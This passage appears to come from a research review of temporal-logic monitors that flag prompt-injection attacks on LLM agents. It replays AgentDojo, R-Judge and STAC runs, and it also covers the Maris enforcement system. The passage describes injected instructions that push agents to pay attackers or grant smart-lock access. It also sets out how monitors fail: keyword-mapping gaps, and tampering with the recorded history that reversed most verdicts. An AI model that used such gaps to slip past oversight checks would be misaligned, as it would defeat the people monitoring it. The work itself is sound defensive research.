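| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

With only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, the 95% confidence interval for the benign firing rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even the lower end would be too high for a gate. If 100 out of 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, the rules would flag about 70 of those runs and 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 42 would come from a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions.

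The rates differ widely between AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking attacks nearly always involve a financial action, but so do most legitimate banking tasks. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo provides, the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

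The benign firing rate may be too high because the researchers counted every run without an injected instruction as harmless. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo's first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attackers' goals. These add up to 124, the number of harmless runs Kekatos and colleagues had before they excluded an empty one. The numbers also match within each setting. Banking, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attackers' goals, and the study has 25 harmless banking runs. So the harmless set probably includes runs in which the agent received an attacker's goal directly as its task. If so, some of the 36 apparent false alarms flagged actions such as sending money to an attacker. Palumbo and colleagues used only the 97 user tasks when they tested FORGE.

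On R-Judge, the rules flagged unsafe records only about 1.4 times as often as safe ones. This is surprising because Yuan and colleagues labelled records by a similar principle. They considered a record unsafe if the agent took a risky action without asking the user to confirm it, even if the user had requested the action. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the fact that most unsafe cases involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, which a monitor can't recognise from the types of the calls.

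That explanation is probably incomplete, because some of the missed cases may be errors in the mapping. Of the 569 records, 414 come from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results. An agent that follows these instructions often makes a harmful call. One instruction is to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The study's keyword list has `grant` under approvals and not under any risky type, so if the tool's name contains that word, the mapping treats the harmful call as an approval. R-Judge also has tool names without underscores, such as `EvernoteManagerSearchNotes`, which keywords like `send_email` and `set_` can't match.

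### An alarm before the harmful call

A gate must act before the harm occurs, so the researchers also checked when the first alarm came. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. For STAC, the first alarm came before the last call in only 11.8% of the chains and at the last call in 61.5%, as expected when only the last call is harmful.

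The AgentDojo figure is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems. The rules flag types of action, so an early alarm may be about a harmless step in the user's own task. If a person approved that step, the rules would allow every later risky action in the run, because any approval satisfies every rule.

### What the agreement of four monitors establishes

Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC chains with four monitors: their own program, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu. All four flagged the same 347 chains. VeriMon's algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu uses a different method from the others, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

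But all four monitors read the same translated log and checked the same rule. If the mapping omits a risky tool, every monitor will miss it. The task was also easy, since 347 of the log's 357 time points were violations, which left the monitors few opportunities to disagree. Their agreement is evidence that the software is correct, but it doesn't show that the rules or the mapping identify attacks well.

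### Why the rules mostly detected types of action

The five rules check the history only for an earlier approval. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the condition `once approve` was false in every run and the rules fired on every action of a risky type. A per-call rule with the same keywords would have given the same verdicts.

Better software for reading the recordings couldn't fix this. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which states the task at the start. The user gets no later turn to approve a proposed action, and none of the 68 tools in the recordings requests approval.

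STAC chains have 2.61 user messages on average, but approvals are still rare. Only six chains contain a tool call that maps to an approval. A search of the user messages found explicit permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful call in only three.

τ-bench provides a useful comparison because the policies that Yao and colleagues wrote for it require the customer's consent before any change. In its recorded runs, the customer sent 7.08 messages on average, which leaves room for approvals. The share of runs with explicit permission before a change was 52.5%, compared with 0.6% in STAC. A rule that requires an approval could therefore distinguish between τ-bench runs.

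The agent attempted to change data in 88.7% of the runs. In about four out of ten of those, the search found no earlier permission, so such a rule would probably fire. Either the agent didn't ask or the customer agreed in words that the search missed. τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure detection on it.

### Two bank transfers

A rule can be more precise when the trace contains useful data. For example, the agent makes the same three calls in two AgentDojo runs.

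| Step | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | the inbox contains a supplier's invoice | the inbox contains an injected request for money |
| `get_transactions` | the supplier's account appears in past payments | the supplier's account appears in past payments |
| `send_money` | to the supplier's account | to the attacker's account |
| general financial rule | fires | fires |
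| payee rule | allows the transfer | fires |

The general rule fires on both transfers because neither run contains an approval. The payee rule instead requires the recipient's account to appear as a sender or recipient in earlier account data:

$$\mathit{always}\ \forall p.\ \bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \mathit{once}\ \mathit{known\_payee}(p)\bigr).$$

The supplier's account meets this condition. The attacker's account appears only in the text of an email, so the rule fires.

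In the banking runs, replacing the general financial rule with the payee rule cut benign firing from 44.0% to 24.0%, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These rates are for one rule at a time, and they were much higher with all five general rules together. A similar rule for email, which requires the recipient to appear in earlier contact data, cut benign firing in the office setting from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

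The fall in benign firing for payments was only five runs, from 11 to 6 out of 25, so Kekatos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 22 models. Benign firing fell for 20 of them and stayed the same for two, with a median reduction of 8 percentage points. It could not have risen, because the payee rule can only fire where the general rule also fires. The new information is the size of the reduction, which was smaller for most models than for GPT-4o.

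The payee rule still fires whenever a user pays someone new, but it may be more accurate than the figures suggest. If nine of the 25 "harmless" banking runs were attackers' goals, as the counts indicate, some of the six remaining alarms may have been correct.

Making one rule more precise also helps less when other rules remain in force. Refining both the payment and email rules reduced the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm only from 29.0% to 24.2% across all four settings, because a run without a payment alarm could still trigger another rule.

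### Protecting the recorded history

An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may also be able to corrupt the history that a monitor relies on. With the researchers' repair, the monitor accepts an account as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually issued, not just in text that looks like account data. In tests on flagged attacks, tampering reversed 94% of the payment verdicts and 99% of the email verdicts before the repair, and none after it. The repair did not change detection or how often the monitor fired on benign traces.

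This result covers only the kinds of tampering that Kekatos and colleagues tried. The repair does not protect against an attacker who can forge a lookup with a matching answer or who controls the tool that answers. It also does not establish whether an account in a genuine answer should be trusted.

The original and repaired rules gave identical verdicts on recordings without tampering, so a benchmark without attacks on the monitor's own records can't show which rule is safe to use.

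Kekatos and colleagues propose three more conditions:

- A trusted contact must date from before the current session.
- An approval must name the exact payee and amount.
- A payment to a new payee needs explicit confirmation.

They couldn't test these because the recordings lack the necessary data.

### Errors in the event mapping

The first version of the keyword list included `ack`, short for "acknowledge". These letters also occur in "Slack", so the mapping classified `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals. Each of these 595 calls switched off all five rules for the rest of its run. The keyword `transaction` caused the opposite error by matching `get_most_recent_transactions`, so reading past payments counted as a financial action.

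The researchers found and corrected these errors after they had their first results. The corrections raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%.

They also labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at the monitor's results. The keywords gave the same type for 47 of them. Using the hand labels, which changed the type of the other seven, raised detection to 79.9% and benign firing to 43.9%. So the keywords miss some risky tools, which lowers the reported false-alarm rate. A stricter mapping, which ignored any tool that matched several types, gave 69.0% detection and 26.0% benign firing. On STAC, detection ranged from 61.7% to 73.1% depending on the mapping.

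The STAC verdicts stayed the same with a different monitor, but up to a tenth of them changed when the mapping did. For a gate with a fixed set of tools, it would be safer to assign every tool a type by hand and require the same for any tool added later.

### Time limits and twelve missing fields

The three corpora record the order of events but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. One of these rules allows the agent to export data only if someone has consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export made 12 hours after the consent, reported one made 48 hours after it, and allowed another made after a fresh consent.

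Of two other rules, one forbids a third use of a device within six hours, and the other requires an authorisation less than eight hours old before a command runs. In a 20-event log of a smart building, MonPoly flagged all six violations and none of the seven compliant actions. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that the researchers generated from seven policies. These results confirm that the time operators work as defined, but they can't show how often agents break such rules, because the same people wrote the rules and the logs.

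To make tests on real recordings possible, the researchers propose that benchmarks store twelve fields for each event.

| Fields | What a policy could check with them |
|---|---|
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | whether an approval or a lookup concerned the same file or payee |
| `actor`, `source`, `trust_domain` | whether a value came from the bank or from an email |
| `approval_id` | which approval permits this action |
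| `session_id` | whether a contact existed before this session |
| `timestamp` | whether an approval has expired |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | what the action changed |

The corpora record tools and actions, but only some of the objects and recipients. The researchers could identify a recipient in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 5.8% of R-Judge records. Most other fields are missing altogether, although the software that runs a benchmark could easily record them at each call.

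More fields alone would not be enough. In AgentDojo, `approval_id` would always be empty, because the user can never approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues would like a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

### What replay cannot measure

A replay shows whether a rule would have fired, but it stopped no agent, so the study measured neither prevention nor lost work. No rule flagged 577 of the successful AgentDojo attacks, which is 8.6% of all attacked runs. With a live gate, the share of successful attacks could be higher than 8.6%, because an agent might find another route after a refusal, or lower, because an early refusal might lead the agent to abandon the attack.

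The benign firing rate has the same limitation. After an unnecessary refusal, an agent may still complete its task, or it may give up. In the live test of FORGE's provenance policy, agents completed only about a quarter of the harmless runs in which the gate refused a call. A benign firing rate of 29.3% could therefore mean substantial lost work, but the replay can't measure how much.

Labels on whole runs also fit a gate poorly, because a gate has to judge one call at a time. *StepGuard* describes a newer benchmark, TS-Bench, with labels on individual steps. Each sample contains the available tools, the history and one proposed call, which is the information a gate has when it decides. These labels could show whether a gate raised an alarm on the harmful call or on a harmless one before it, but measuring whether the gate prevents harm still requires a running agent.

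### Maris: MonPoly inside a running system

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses MonPoly as a gate for agents that work together. It adds each proposed message or tool call to the recorded history and runs MonPoly on the result. If MonPoly finds a violation, Maris can block the action, allow it with a warning, or mask certain fields and let the rest through.

In Maris, agents may communicate only in structured messages with predefined fields, so each message or call translates directly into an event without a keyword mapping. If a message has the wrong format, the agent must rewrite it. Structured messages avoid errors like the one with `ack`, but developers have to define every permitted message in advance, with help from a language model.

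In one test application, four agents select patients for a health campaign and write to them. The agent that queries the patient database sends its results to a shared conversation. Only the agent that writes to patients needs their names and phone numbers, so Maris masks these fields for the other recipients. In 80% of the runs without Maris, patient data reached an agent that shouldn't have had it. In a travel application, sensitive booking data leaked in every run without Maris. With Maris, neither leak occurred, and the agents completed every task in both applications.

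Cui and colleagues thus measured both prevention and completed work, which the replay could not. But they tested only three applications with 20 generated tasks each, all with GPT-4o-mini. Their tests of rules about time and consent were also artificial: they shifted timestamps to make patient data look out of date, and inserted or removed consent events. Maris blocked every violation created this way, but these tests don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work.

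Enforcement added about 4.9% to the running time on average. Each check took roughly 15 to 34 milliseconds, compared with an average of under 0.1 milliseconds for EnfPoly. Maris is probably slower because it restarts MonPoly for every proposed action and, for rules about earlier events, makes it reread the whole history, whereas EnfPoly updates stored tables. Checking those rules would therefore take Maris longer as a session goes on.

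One of the printed policies is also too weak for its purpose. It is meant to ensure that agents contact patients only using recent data, so it requires a database query within the hour before a message is sent. But the formula doesn't connect the query to the recipients. If an agent looked up diabetes patients a minute ago, the policy would also allow messages to a month-old list of cancer patients.
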